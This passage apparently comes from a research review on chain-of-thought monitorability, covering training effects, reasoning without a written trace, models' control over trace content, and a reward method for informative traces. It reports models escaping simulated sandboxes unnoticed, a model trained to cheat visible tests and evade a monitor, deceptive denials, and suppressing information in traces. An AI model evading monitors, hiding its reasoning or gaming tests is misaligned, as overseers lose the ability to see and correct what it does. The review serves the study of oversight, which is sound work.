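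| Training questions | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column probably overstates the gains because it uses the best score from the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would produce a positive result. The differences between rows are still informative. Practice in following detailed instructions helped most at first, and varied training kept helping for longer. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions made it slightly harder to monitor on science and much harder to monitor on programming.

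Greater ability did not reliably make models easier to monitor, and in some subjects monitorability fell as ability rose. Developers therefore can't take rising scores as a sign that a model's reasoning is becoming easier to read.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gains. They found that monitorability rose as the model's responses became more predictable and as it paid more attention to the prompt, not because its answers depended more on the trace. A model that attends more closely to its prompt may mention a hint more often, which helps the monitor, without relying any more on its written steps. Monitorability therefore improved without evidence that faithfulness did.

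### Solving hard problems without a trace

The reports from late 2026 are less encouraging. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured two properties that, as they increase, should make traces less dependable. One is no-trace capability, which is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The other is control over the trace, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains.

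Their first finding concerns the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Developers measure how well a base model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pₜ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct token 50% has a perplexity of 2.

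Pachocki and colleagues found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved models' reasoning when they write no trace. A plausible reason is that people often write down a result without the steps. A model that can work out 17 × 24 in a single pass will be better at predicting the 408 in a text that gives only the answer. Getting better at predicting text would then make some written steps unnecessary.

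draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. The post argues that lower perplexity consistently leads to more no-trace ability. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have learned from more text. For predicting how traces will fare, the distinction may not matter much, since developers are pursuing all of these at once.

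The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the same ability from outside the companies. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on the institute's tests of unreleased models and reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

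In one of these tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without written steps, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The limit for the models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how much hidden reasoning the model did. A student might need 40 minutes to find the key idea in a problem, but a model that has seen similar problems may recall it at once.

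The jump also shows that a limit on serial depth does not limit how hard a problem a model can solve. OpenAI says Astra's computation is about as deep as GPT-4's, so most of the improvement probably came from what the model does within each pass.

According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's system card, its safety report on the model, confirms that reading traces is substantially less effective for Astra than for Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater ability, not to recurrent depth or direct pressure on the traces. That is compatible with the November finding about architecture, which concerned only some changes. The commentary objects that OpenAI hasn't considered the effect of the training text, which may now include many descriptions of companies monitoring traces.

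No-trace capability, meaning what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, is a proxy for monitorability, which depends on what the model actually writes. A model that could solve a problem without a trace may still write one, because training taught it to or because doing so makes mistakes less likely. But as no-trace capability grows, readers lose one reason to trust the trace, which is that the model could not have done the task without it.

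### Control over what the trace contains

In March 2026, results on models' ability to control their reasoning traces had looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test with more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 reasoning models tested followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces, depending on the model. Models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, then kept failing.

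Larger models had more control over their reasoning traces, but control fell as the traces grew longer. It also fell by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, however, Pachocki and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control.

The two findings are compatible, because the March result on training came from one small model given reinforcement learning only on mathematics. The scoring method may explain much of the fall. A model with a 99% chance of following an instruction in each sentence will follow it throughout 82% of 20-sentence traces but only 13% of 200-sentence traces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes traces longer, so the score can fall sharply even if the model's control over each sentence stays the same.

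The training questions probably also affect how well models can control their reasoning traces. Mathematics problems don't reward a model for following instructions about style, but a leading developer also trains its models on tasks that reward following instructions precisely. If that skill carries over to the trace, the kind of training that most improved monitorability in Xiong and colleagues' experiments could also give models more control over what they reveal. Neither study tested this.

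AISI's results fit the explanation about length. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to.

Control is therefore also a somewhat distant proxy. Writing in lowercase doesn't hide anything, and a model that fails to write without capitals might still be able to leave out a compromising fact. Models with greater control also won't necessarily use it. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, which found that the model generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed. They suggest that developers track a model's tendency to suppress information separately from its ability to do so.

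### Monitoring actions alone

If traces become less informative, monitors will have to rely more on what models do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) covers this kind of monitoring in its definition of monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

The institute tested action-only monitoring by having models try to escape simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the sandbox with the weakest protections without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in under 15% of attempts, and the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by a code name, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

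The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The results directly measure detection in a simulation, but they don't show how many of the escapes a monitor that read the trace would have caught. They suggest that monitoring actions alone would be a weak substitute for reading traces.

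### Training models to write informative traces

Most developers' efforts to protect traces consist of leaving them alone during training. Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that makes them more informative. The model writes several traces for the same question x, each followed by an output. The reward for trace zᵢ with output oᵢ is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

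where n is the number of traces and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when the output is much more probable after its own trace than after the others. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20% after each of three others. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 80% after all four traces, the reward is zero.

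This does reward the text of the trace, which OpenAI's policy avoids, but no monitor judges the text, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. Two other features also limit the risks. The most informative traces earn no extra credit, which directs the training towards the least informative ones. The model is also penalized if it starts to produce different outputs after the same trace, which discourages it from giving words a private meaning.

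The researchers first tested the method on three models whose traces other training had made less informative:

| Model and earlier training | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to write short traces | Grade for legibility and coverage, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to pass visible tests and evade a monitor | Cheating solutions caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
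| GPT-OSS-120B, trained on documents about hiding product defects and being monitored | Deceptive denials caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model had scored 3.79 before it learned to write short traces, so the method recovered a little over half of a fairly small loss. It kept about 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

The other two models also behaved better. The programming model's cheating fell from 86% of its solutions to 27%, and correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%. Further tests showed that most of this change came from the model writing different traces. It could already turn such traces into correct code. The training therefore did more to replace bad behaviour than to reveal it, though the monitor also caught more of the remaining cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

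A model could earn this reward simply by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues removed such copies and found that monitoring worked almost as well without them. In models that hadn't been damaged first, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from partial traces, even though the traces had become shorter.

The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Before the extra training, the programming model's traces often described a general solution when its code only listed the expected outputs. Afterwards, the traces more often described what the code did, and cutting them short had a larger effect on the output. In the tests of unsafe responses, however, the trace's influence on the outcome did not increase. The researchers also used Du and colleagues' method to measure the share of traces with at least one step that changed the probability of the final answer. For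 the model trained to write short traces, this share rose from 37% to 42% on hard science questions, a difference well within the measurement uncertainty.

The largest model in these experiments was GPT-OSS-120B, which is much less capable than the models in the late 2026 reports. Anwar and colleagues don't know whether the gains would last through further training or hold up against deliberate evasion by a model. The method would also need a lot of compute for agents, because it has to sample and score many alternative continuations of a long task.

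A more basic limit, which follows from the formula, is that the method can make a trace more informative only where different traces lead to different outputs. A capable model will answer 408 to 17 × 24 after almost any trace, so every trace earns a reward close to zero, whether or not it describes how the network got the answer. As models become able to solve more problems without writing anything down, the method may help on fewer tasks.
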